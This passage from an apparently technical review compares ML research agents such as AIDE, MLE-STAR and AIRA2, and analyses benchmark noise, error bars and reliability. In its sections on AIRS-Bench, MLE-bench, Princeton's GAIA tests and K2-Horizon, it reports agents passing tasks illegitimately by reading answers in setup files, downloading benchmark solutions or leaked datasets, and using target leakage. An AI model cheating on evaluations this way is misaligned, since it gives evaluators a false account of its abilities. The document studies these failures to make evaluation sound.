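$$\text{UCT}(A) = 1.5 + \sqrt{\frac{2.30}{8}} \approx 2.04, \qquad \text{UCT}(B) = 1.0 + \sqrt{\frac{2.30}{2}} \approx 2.07$$

The search goes to B, although A has the better average. If B's next revision earns only one more point, B drops to about 1.89 and the search returns to A. With $C = 0.5$, the search would have stayed with A from the start.

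This reward treats a tiny improvement the same as a huge one. Toledo and colleagues instead use the average validation score, rescaled between the worst and best scores seen so far. ML-Master also stops revising a script after too many failed improvements or too many failed repairs in a row.

Tree search needs many evaluations, and in machine learning each one may take hours. ArchPilot therefore trains most candidates for a single pass over 10% of the data. It combines several scores from these short runs, and once it has at least five full training runs, it refits the scores' weights to predict the full results. When the weights change noticeably, it restarts the tree because the old rewards are no longer comparable with new ones. On MLE-bench Lite, ArchPilot beat 66% of human teams on average, compared with 60% for ML-Master and 55% for AIDE. However, each short-run score predicts the final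 result less reliably than a full training run would.

### Evolution over a population

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scripts and breeds new ones from it. In the version that Toledo and colleagues tested, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness:

$$p(v) = \frac{F(v)}{\sum_u F(u)}$$

The program then either improves one parent or combines two, which is called crossover. The offspring replace the weakest members of the population. If one nuclei script has a good denoising step and another adapts the minimum area to each image, crossover can put both features into a single script. AIDE would have to rediscover one of them in the other's branch.

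### Finding the part that matters

These policies all determine which script to change, but not which part of it. MLE-STAR, a system by Nam and colleagues, selects the part through an ablation study, which disables or alters one part at a time and measures the effect.

It begins with a web search for four suitable models, writes a simple script for each, and ranks the scripts by validation score. Starting from the best, it tries to add the others one by one, averaging their predictions, and stops when the score no longer improves. Two nested loops then refine the merged script. In the outer loop:

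1. The backbone writes a program that alters or disables two or three parts of the current script and prints the score of each variant.
2. Another model call summarises the results.
3. A third call picks the block of code with the largest effect, preferably one that MLE-STAR hasn't refined yet, and suggests a plan for it.

In the inner loop, MLE-STAR tries four plans for that block and leaves the rest of the script unchanged. It uses the earlier plans and their scores to write each new plan. The best version replaces the current script only if it improves the score. The outer loop runs four times, so refining one script takes at least 4 × (1 + 4) = 20 program runs, not counting debugging.

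On the nuclei job, disabling the denoising filter might raise the error from 12% to 13%, while disabling the minimum area might raise it to 31%. MLE-STAR would then work on the minimum area, perhaps replacing the fixed number with one that depends on the typical object size in each image. A weakness of this method is that the most important block isn't always the one with the most room for improvement. Disabling the segmentation model would ruin the count, even if that model were already the best available.

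Nam and colleagues tested MLE-STAR on MLE-bench Lite, with three runs of each task and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the backbone. The full system also builds two solutions in parallel and spends five rounds looking for a good way to combine them. Their ablation varies this last step:

| System | Any medal | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| MLE-STAR, one solution | 37.9% | 25.8% |
| MLE-STAR, better of the solutions by validation score | 42.4% | 28.8% |
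| MLE-STAR, average of their predictions | 43.9% | 25.8% |
| MLE-STAR, combination designed by the agent | 43.9% | 30.3% |

Each medal rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so we can't rank the ways of combining solutions from the table. MLE-STAR's lead over AIDE is more reliable, and 12 points of it remain without any combining. But those 12 points come from the web search, the merging, the choice of block and several automatic checks together. On image classification, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a network from 2015, while MLE-STAR mostly used newer ones, so better starting models could explain much of the lead. The first refinements helped most, which Nam and colleagues credit to the ablation studies. But early gains are usually the largest in any search, so a comparison with a version that picked blocks at random would better test whether the ablation studies helped.

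Two of the checks were each tested on one competition. One looks for data leakage, where a script uses information it won't have at test time. Without this check, the agent built features from the answer it was supposed to predict, which raised validation accuracy from 0.819 to 0.868 but lowered test accuracy from 0.803 to 0.734. The other check looks for data files the script ignored. In a task on the properties of materials, it made the agent use files describing the crystal structures, and the error fell from 0.0591 to 0.0559.

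### AIRA-dojo: better operators before better policies

Toledo and colleagues asked whether the operators or the search policy limited AIDE. They built a common environment, AIRA-dojo, in which they could swap either one without changing the other. Most of their runs used MLE-bench Lite with the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

With AIDE's own operators, the choice of search policy hardly mattered. Tree search gave nearly the same medal rate with $C$ set to 0, 0.25 or 0.75, and evolutionary search was no better. A policy can only choose among the scripts that the operators produce, so if each revision is much like the last, it makes little difference which script the agent revises next.

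The new operators are therefore designed for more variety. They prompt the backbone to make simple changes to a script with few revisions and more ambitious ones as revisions accumulate. When drafting or improving, the backbone receives only earlier revisions of the same script, but when debugging, it receives the whole chain of attempted repairs so that it doesn't undo a fix and then redo it. The prompts also encourage longer reasoning, which about doubled the backbone's output tokens.

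With the greedy policy, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching from greedy to tree search added only about 2 points. The environment had a larger effect than either change. AIDE with the o1-preview model won medals in 35.2% of runs in OpenAI's tests and 45.9% in AIRA-dojo. Hardware may account for part of the difference, since each agent in AIRA-dojo had its own H200, a fast GPU. Comparing published scores from different environments can therefore be misleading, because the environment can change a score more than a new algorithm does.

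### Why a noisy score misleads

AIRA-dojo also showed that an agent loses test performance by trusting its validation scores. AIDE's validation results kept improving through the 24 hours, while its test results levelled off and slipped slightly.

Some of this is statistical. Suppose an agent has 100 equally good solutions and keeps the one with the highest validation score. Each score equals the solution's true quality plus random noise, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will then be about 2.5 points above the true quality. The gap is about 1.5 points with 10 solutions and 3.2 with 1,000.

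If the solutions really are equally good, this luck only makes the agent overconfident. It does more damage when they differ. Let their true quality have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the noise a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, then on average only a fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any solution's apparent lead over the average is real. The rest is luck. For 100 solutions with $\tau = 1$:

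| Noise $\sigma$ | Apparent lead of the submission | Its real lead | Real lead of the best solution | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.51 | 1.39 |

The last column shows the selection gap, the difference in test score between the solution the agent submitted and the best one it found. When the noise is twice as large as the real differences between solutions, the agent loses more than half of the improvement from its search.

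Toledo and colleagues measured the loss from relying on validation scores by letting the harness see the test scores, which a real agent can't do. Using test scores only to pick the final submission raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. Using them throughout the search as well brought the total gain over normal running to 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolution, 15 for the greedy policy with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE. For tree search and evolution, the final choice accounted for the whole loss. For the greedy agents it accounted for more than 60%, and the rest probably arose because a lucky validation score led the agent to keep revising the wrong script. Submitting several solutions is a partial remedy. Taking the best test result among the top three by validation score added about 10 points, but many real tasks allow only one submission.

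How much noise affects a comparison also depends on whether each script draws its own validation set. If all nuclei scripts use the same 30 images, easy images raise every script's score by about the same amount and don't change the ranking much. If each script picks its own 30, one may rank higher just because its images were easier. In AIDE and AIRA-dojo, each script splits the data itself and reports its own score, usually an average over five splits.

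### AIRA2

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AIRA-dojo, designed AIRA2 to remove three of the earlier system's limits. AIRA-dojo ran one experiment at a time, its operators were single prompts, and its scripts computed their own scores.

AIRA2 gives each of its eight workers a new task as soon as it is free, so a worker that finishes a ten-minute experiment doesn't have to wait for another's nine-hour one. The task is to revise an existing solution or, 15% of the time, to combine two. Each worker is a ReAct agent that can look at the data, run small trials and fix its own crashes before it submits a solution. A separate program then scores the solution on hidden data, using one 10% set to guide the search and another to make the final choice.

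To choose parents, AIRA2 sorts the $N$ solutions by score and gives the best one $N$ points, the next one $N-1$, and so on down to 1 point for the worst. A solution with $k$ points becomes a parent with probability

$$p = \frac{k^{1/T}}{1^{1/T} + 2^{1/T} + \dots + N^{1/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the rule prefers the top ranks. AIRA2 sets it to 0.2, so the exponent is 5. With four candidates:

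| Rank | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4^5 = 1024$ | 78.8% |
| 2 | $3^5 = 243$ | 18.7% |
| 3 | $2^5 = 32$ | 2.5% |
| 4 | $1^5 = 1$ | 0.1% |

The rule is close to greedy here, but it spreads selection over more candidates as the population grows. With 100 candidates, the best one has only about a 6% chance of being selected, and the top ten together have 47%. Ranks also have the same scale in every competition, unlike the raw scores used in fitness-proportional selection, which run from 0 to 1 in one competition and into the thousands in another.

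One AIRA2 run shows why it helps to keep a solution that looks worse. The task was to predict magnetic interactions between atoms. AIRA2 modified a good neural network to predict a related quantity as well, which lowered the score. A greedy loop would have discarded this version. A later worker received it, saw that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance and was still making progress, and trained a larger network for longer. The resulting solution won a bronze medal. Combining it with the data preparation from a much weaker solution led to silver and eventually gold.

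Hambardzumyan and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Every version ran three times on each of the 30 tasks, with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as the backbone. The table gives the mean percentile rank:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Single-prompt operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
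| Independent attempts, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are about 3.5 to 4 points. Much of that comes from variation in task difficulty, which affects every version alike, so comparisons between versions are probably more precise than the standard errors suggest. Differences of two or three points are still doubtful.

AIRA-dojo scored 39.5 on these tasks after 24 hours with the same backbone, so even AIRA2 with one GPU did much better.

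In the version of AIRA2 without evolution, eight agents repeatedly wrote solutions with no memory of earlier attempts, and the harness submitted the best one. This version started well but gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours, and it finished close to the version with a single GPU. The experiment is good evidence for revising solutions, but weaker evidence for evolution in particular, because a greedy policy would also have let AIRA2 build on earlier work.

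Multi-step operators scored only 5.5 points higher than single-prompt operators after 3 hours, and their lead shrank to 3.2 points after 24 hours and 2.3 after 72. A single prompt can't run a script and correct its errors, but the search can send the broken script and its output to the next prompt for another attempt.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the percentile rank of $N$ agents after $t$ hours:

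$$P(N,t) = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha \log(\gamma t + 1)\log(\beta N + 1)$$

With $\alpha = 0.973$, $\gamma = 2.631$, $\beta = 4.854$ and base-10 logarithms, the formula fits the results for one to eight agents closely overall ($R^2 = 0.98$). It is less reliable for deciding whether to buy more GPUs. At 24 hours it predicts that eight agents will beat four by about 4 points, but the measured difference was 0.6. At 72 hours it predicts that eight agents will lead by 3.6 points, but they scored half a point lower than four.

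The same formula gives $\sqrt{\gamma C/\beta}$ as the best number of agents for a fixed budget of $C$ GPU-hours. For 192 GPU-hours, that means ten agents running for about 19 hours each. With the values fitted to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which improves quickly and then levels off, it means four agents running for 48 hours each.

### Noise or overfitting?

Changing the scoring had the largest effect in the ablation. With self-reported scores, AIRA2 lost 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, and it stopped improving after the first day. The paper's text gives somewhat smaller losses of 13.0 and 18.4 points.

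Earlier researchers had attributed such stalls to overfitting, meaning that the agent adapts its solutions to peculiarities of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was noise in the evaluation. They reproduced the stall with self-reported scores, but it disappeared when they kept the validation data fixed and hidden from the agent. They also compared choosing the final submission using the data that had guided the search with choosing it using data not used in the search. If the agent had overfitted to the first set, selection on the second should have given clearly better results. The difference was marginal, and both choices were within about 4 percentile points of the best solution available.

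The results for individual tasks support this. If long searches overfitted badly, test results should have fallen on many tasks between 24 and 72 hours. With Gemini 3.0, the average percentile rank fell on only two of the 30 tasks, by about 2 points each. Overfitting could still have slowed the gains on other tasks, and it is a greater risk where the hidden 10% contains only a few dozen examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that it may become a problem as agents get more compute.

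The hidden evaluation also removed the effects of scoring bugs, not only random noise. Under the simple model above, random noise can make progress very slow, but trying more solutions never makes the expected submission worse, because a higher score is still weak evidence of a better solution. With a scoring bug, trying more solutions can make the submission worse. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, one agent's script stored the correct answers as words but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function returned an error of exactly 0, a perfect result, for any predictions. A search that relies on this score will keep the script as its best solution for the rest of the run.

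Such bugs become more likely to decide the outcome as the search goes on. If one script in 200 has such a bug, the chance of at least one appearing is 39% after 100 scripts and 78% after 300. The leak that Nam and colleagues found has a similar effect, since it raised the validation score by a wide margin and would do so again on any split that includes the answers. A hidden, external evaluation protects against such bugs and leaks, and against lucky splits. The ablation removed all these protections at once, so its results don't separate their contributions.

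The decline is also less certain than the stall. With self-reported scores, AIRA2's percentile rank fell from 56.8 to 56.3 between 24 and 72 hours, well within the margin of error, and its medal rate rose by a point. Toledo and colleagues had found that their improved agents kept getting better over five days while grading themselves. There is therefore good evidence against severe overfitting, at least for searches of this length, but only partial evidence that random noise explains the earlier results. Either way, an agent should not choose its own validation data or compute its own score.

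Hiding the labels protects an evaluation only if the agent can't find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they read the code, they found problems with five of those 11 results. In a task with questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, including the answers, and looked up the test questions in it.

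## How agents are scored and how much their results vary

Noise in benchmark scores can lead researchers to choose the wrong agent, just as noise in validation scores can lead an agent to submit the wrong script. Benchmark scores vary because the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, the average depends on which tasks are included, and some graders accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Results also depend on which score the researchers report.

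### What the common scores measure

The medal rate is the share of runs that pass a threshold, so its meaning depends on how far apart the human scores were. Chan and colleagues warn that three of the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite have very little difference between the top score and the median. On these tasks, a tiny and possibly accidental gain in accuracy can move an agent from the middle of the leaderboard to a gold medal. Percentile rank has the same weakness because it measures how many people the agent beat, but not by how much. Neither metric shows whether a solution is good enough to use, since the winning program in a nucleus-counting competition could still be wrong by 25% if everyone did badly.

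When the output is a report or a plan, there may be no number to compare. Researchers then often have a language model grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) contains a rubric for spotting leaked answers in the record of a run. The grader gives 0 if the agent doesn't seem able to reach the answer, 2 if it can reach forbidden material that isn't enough to pass the task, and 3 if it demonstrably used the answer and passed because of it.

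A rubric can capture what a pass/fail test misses, such as whether the agent looked at its outlines before it trusted the total. But the grader may credit an agent that only wrote that it had looked. The scores are also labels more than quantities, so an average of 1.5 could mean that half the runs cheated and half were clean, or that all of them were slightly suspicious. The grade also depends on the grading model and its prompt, so someone has to compare a sample of grades with human judgements.

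### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most agent benchmarks just record success or failure. If an agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k$$

These are the chances of success on one attempt, on at least one of $k$ attempts, and on all $k$ attempts at the same task (the last is usually written pass^k in text). Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ enormously on the other two:

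| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent with a pass@1 of $p$ can have a pass^k anywhere between $p^k$ and $p$. The two agents in the table also need different supervision. Someone has to check every run of the agent that fails at random, while for the other, someone only has to find out once which tasks it can't do.

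High pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer with good tests can run an agent eight times and keep the version that passes. A laboratory that gets eight different nucleus counts for a new image can't tell which is right without counting by hand. Pass^k is more relevant for a pipeline that an agent rebuilds every night without supervision.

Nobody knows the true $p_i$, so researchers estimate these quantities from repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use the standard formulas for a task with $c$ successes in $m$ runs:

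$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. Of the 120 ways to pick three of those runs, 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 29%, and 119 contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 99%. Cubing 0.7 would give 34% for pass^3, but this shortcut overestimates it on average.

### 60,000 runs on 500 tasks

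Bjarnason and colleagues studied how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated under the same conditions. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has resolved the issue. The researchers combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

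The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. At temperature zero, Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, scored from 60.6% to 66.6% with the same harness. The standard deviations, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, are a better guide to the variation because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs.

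Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six comparisons and rose in four, though with only ten runs each, those rises could be luck. Runs still differed partly because a server processes many requests together, and the rounding of its arithmetic depends on what else it is processing. Zero temperature also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one harness.

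The runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, a model had to add a method to part of Django, a web framework. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to a single file and inserted the method where it broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. But early divergence can't by itself explain failure, because pairs of runs that both succeed diverge early too.

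The study also shows where real agents lie between the two extremes in the table above:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Both agents' results are much more consistent across runs than if each attempt were an independent coin flip, because they find some tasks easy and can't solve others. But the number of tasks DeepSWE-preview solves in all five runs is less than half the number it solves in an average run.

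To find out how many runs a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true difference between two agents is $\Delta$, each agent needs

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole benchmark. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in the study, this gives:

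| True difference | $\sigma$ = 0.7 | $\sigma$ = 1.5 | $\sigma$ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A paper that reports a two-point improvement from one run of each system therefore gives little evidence that one system is better. All three models are weak by late 2026 standards, and an agent that solves nearly every task can vary less between runs. However, both harnesses kept the full history of each run, while many commercial ones summarise long histories, which may add variation.

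### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where an average success rate isn't enough. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
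- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

Their overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety stays separate, because a rare disaster would vanish in an average.

The team tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded each request in five ways and changed the tools' data formats. In another test, it made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

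To measure outcome consistency, the team takes the share of successful runs on each task, $s$, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

$$(2s-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in the formula that gave every task with mixed results a 0. With only five runs, even the corrected score is slightly too high. A task that truly succeeds half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because some runs agree by chance. Rabanser and colleagues chose to describe the runs they observed rather than correct for this.

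Consistency also has nothing to do with being right. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which had results for 15 agents in late November 2026, the least accurate agent has one of the higher outcome consistencies, because it fails so dependably:

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
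| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

These figures average the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists them separately, with overall consistency of 0.61 on what is evidently GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

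Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. That is fair as a description of their index, but the way they built the index accounts for some of it. Robustness was already above 0.9 for most agents, so it had little room to rise. Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from predictability, which Rabanser and colleagues measure with the Brier score:

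$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (c_t - y_t)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $c_t$ is the agent's confidence on task $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reported complete confidence would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent on the tracker comes very close to this, with a Brier score of 0.81 and an accuracy of 80.0%. It scored 0.54 on a separate test of whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, where guessing gives 0.5. Its confidence is therefore almost useless for deciding which results to check, although its predictability score looks good.

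The study's more worrying finding for someone who wants to use an agent is that several models did noticeably worse when someone rephrased the request without changing its meaning, though most coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied their order.

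### Why error bars disagree

A score of 63.5% can be used to estimate how an agent would do on the same test again or on other tasks of the same kind. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. They need different error bars, and two models can differ clearly on one benchmark without good evidence that they differ in general.

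Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance in the same way:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between tasks} + \text{average variance between runs of a task}$$

Devstral-2 with the nano-agent harness, for example, averaged 63.5% on 500 tasks at its normal temperature, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.1 points. The total standard error for one run is $\sqrt{0.635 \times 0.365/500}$, or 2.15 points. Removing the run-to-run variation leaves $\sqrt{2.15^2 - 1.1^2} \approx 1.9$ points that come from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs would reduce the 1.1 to about 0.35, but only adding tasks would reduce the 1.9.

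This explains an odd difference between two error margins in the main results table for AIRA2, the evolutionary agent with eight GPUs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give AIRA2's 24-hour medal rate on 30 tasks as 72.2 ± 4.7%, and the same table lists 78.9 ± 1.1% for its rival CobraAgent. CobraAgent's rate looks about four times as precise, although both figures are consistent with three runs of each task.

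The two bars come from different calculations. A rate of 72.2% is 65 medals in 90 runs, and if all 90 runs were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.722 \times 0.278}{90}} = 4.7 \text{ points}$$

which is exactly the published figure. CobraAgent's 78.9% is 71 medals in 90 runs, and the same formula would give it 4.3 points. Its published 1.1 fits another method. If its three passes through the 30 tasks won 24, 24 and 23 medals, the three averages are 80.0%, 80.0% and 76.7%. Their standard deviation is 1.9 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives 1.1.

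CobraAgent's bar therefore estimates how much its score would change if the agent were run again on the same 30 tasks. AIRA2's bar also includes the differences between easy and hard tasks, so it is too wide for that purpose. It is still too narrow for predicting performance on new tasks, because three runs of the same task are not independent. If the agent always won a medal on some tasks and never did on the others, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the standard error would be 8.2 points. The right standard error for new tasks is between 4.7 and 8.2 points.

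CobraAgent's error bar of 1.1 points is also unreliable, since it rests on three scores that happened to be close together. On OpenAI's leaderboard for all 75 competitions, several agents have an error bar of ± 0.00 on one group of tasks because they won the same number of medals in every pass. Pooling the error bars of the eight rivals in the AIRA2 table that seem to have had three passes each gives a better estimate, a typical standard error of 2.6 points.

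This changes how the two agents compare. CobraAgent leads in medal rate by 6.7 points, or six medals. If each agent had a standard error of 1.1 points, that lead would be more than four standard errors of the difference and would look decisive. With a standard error of 2.6 points each, it is 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. The evidence for AIRA2's 8.8-point lead in percentile rank is stronger. The pooled standard error for percentile rank is about 1.6 points, so the lead is around four standard errors of the difference, provided that AIRA2 varies about as much between passes as its rivals do. That result applies to these 30 tasks, and the two agents might compare differently on others.

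The same pooled figure implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 points for a single pass through the 30 tasks. By the formula above, three passes per agent can reliably detect only differences in medal rate of about 10 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 13 passes per agent.

Researchers can get much more out of the same runs by comparing agents task by task. Suppose two agents get these percentile ranks:

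| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 91 | 4 |
| 2 | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| 3 | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| 4 | 88 | 83 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 62.6 | 58.0 | 4.6 |

Treating the columns as separate samples gives a difference of 4.6 ± 20 points, which is too imprecise to show which agent is better. In the last column, the standard error is only 0.5 because the tasks' difficulty affects both agents equally and cancels out. Real agents' scores don't rise and fall together this closely, but pairing still helps. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that pairing the results and averaging repeated runs cuts the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Pairing requires the results for each task, which a leaderboard of averages doesn't contain.

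### Leaked answers, contamination and faulty graders

Running an agent more times doesn't correct a score that is wrong for the same reason every time. For example, an agent that can read the answers will get a high score with a small error bar.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) separates three kinds of benchmark contamination, each of which needs its own evidence. The solutions may have been available when developers trained the model, the agent may have been able to reach them during the test, or the harness itself may have put them in the prompt or the grader's input.

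Princeton found leaks of the last two kinds in its own GAIA tests. The harness gave the agent one item from a file but left the whole file, including the correct answer, in a folder the agent could read. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases, the agent went directly to a website with a copy of the answers. The team removed the answers from the file, disguised the paths and blocked the sites it knew of.

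MLE-bench has similar leaks. Besides the kidney task, where the correct outlines were in the agent's folder, Chan and colleagues list a gesture-recognition task whose test files contain the labels and a phone-positioning task whose log files make a perfect score trivial to get. In a task to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, one column names the giver if there was one. This task is one of the 22 in MLE-bench Lite, so the column alone can raise an agent's medal rate by 4.5 percentage points.

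Leaked answers matter only if agents use them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on an open-source family of models, measures how often this happened on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The tested model passed 500 of 712 attempts, or 70.2%. A language model then read each run and flagged 24 of the passes as illegitimate. In eight, the agent had read the expected answer in the scripts that set up the task, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solutions. In one run, opening a database deleted a log that the agent was supposed to recover, and the agent found the solution on GitHub instead. Without the 24 flagged passes, the score falls to 66.9%, a drop larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

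The problem seems to be common. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used allowed this kind of cheating, either through old versions of the code stored with the task or through web search. After the Laguna developers patched the stored code, a language-model judge and a manual review found no significant cheating by the Laguna models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that web search can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was clean when it was built.

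Contamination in training is harder to prove. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna et al., 2026) cites success rates of about 77% on SWE-bench and 36% on SWE-bench-Live, a continuously updated variant. Models that had memorised old solutions would produce such a gap, but so would harder new tasks. The cleanest remedy is to keep the test data private. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

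Faulty graders can make scores too high, when a weak test passes bad work (such as by checking the total number of nuclei but not their outlines), or too low, when a wrong answer key fails good work. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. All the agents were more accurate on those tasks. Their confidence also matched their results better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confidently right look overconfident.

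### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Even with a perfect benchmark, two published scores may reflect different resources. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues switched AIRA2's backbone from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1, its medal rate rose from 57.8% to 72.2%. Another agent, MLEvolve, also scored 57.8% with Gemini 3.0, but used one GPU where AIRA2 used eight. Running time also matters. On OpenAI's leaderboard, PiEvolve scored 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24, although the leaderboard counts missing runs as failures, which may distort both figures. MLEvolve also scored 61.3% on the leaderboard, in 12 hours.

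To show that one harness or search method is better than another, researchers therefore need to keep the following the same:

- the tasks, including the version of the data and the grader
- the backbone and its settings, such as temperature and the limit on reasoning
- the hardware, the time limit and the budget for model calls
- what the agent can reach, including the web, old solutions and test scores
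- the number of runs, and how crashed or missing runs count
- the rule for choosing the final submission

They should then publish the result of every run, so that others can compare the agents task by task. An average over runs gives extra weight to tasks that were run more often, and this affects Hambardzumyan and colleagues' percentages. Their three runs per task should add up to 90, but the medal rates for the version with self-reported scores are all multiples of 1/101, and those for the version without evolution are multiples of 1/85. Some tasks must therefore have had more runs than others.

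Agents that use different numbers of GPUs can't be compared at equal time and equal GPU-hours at once. AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 beats CobraAgent by 8.8 percentile points when both run for 24 hours. But AIRA2 uses eight GPUs, so it uses as many GPU-hours in 3 hours as CobraAgent does in 24. After 3 hours, AIRA2 has a percentile rank of 71.7 and a medal rate of 54.4%, compared with 72.7 and 78.9% for CobraAgent after 24 hours. Comparing at equal time is more useful to a laboratory that needs a pipeline by tomorrow, while comparing at equal GPU-hours is more useful to one that pays for each GPU-hour.

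## Elaborate search compared with simple sampling

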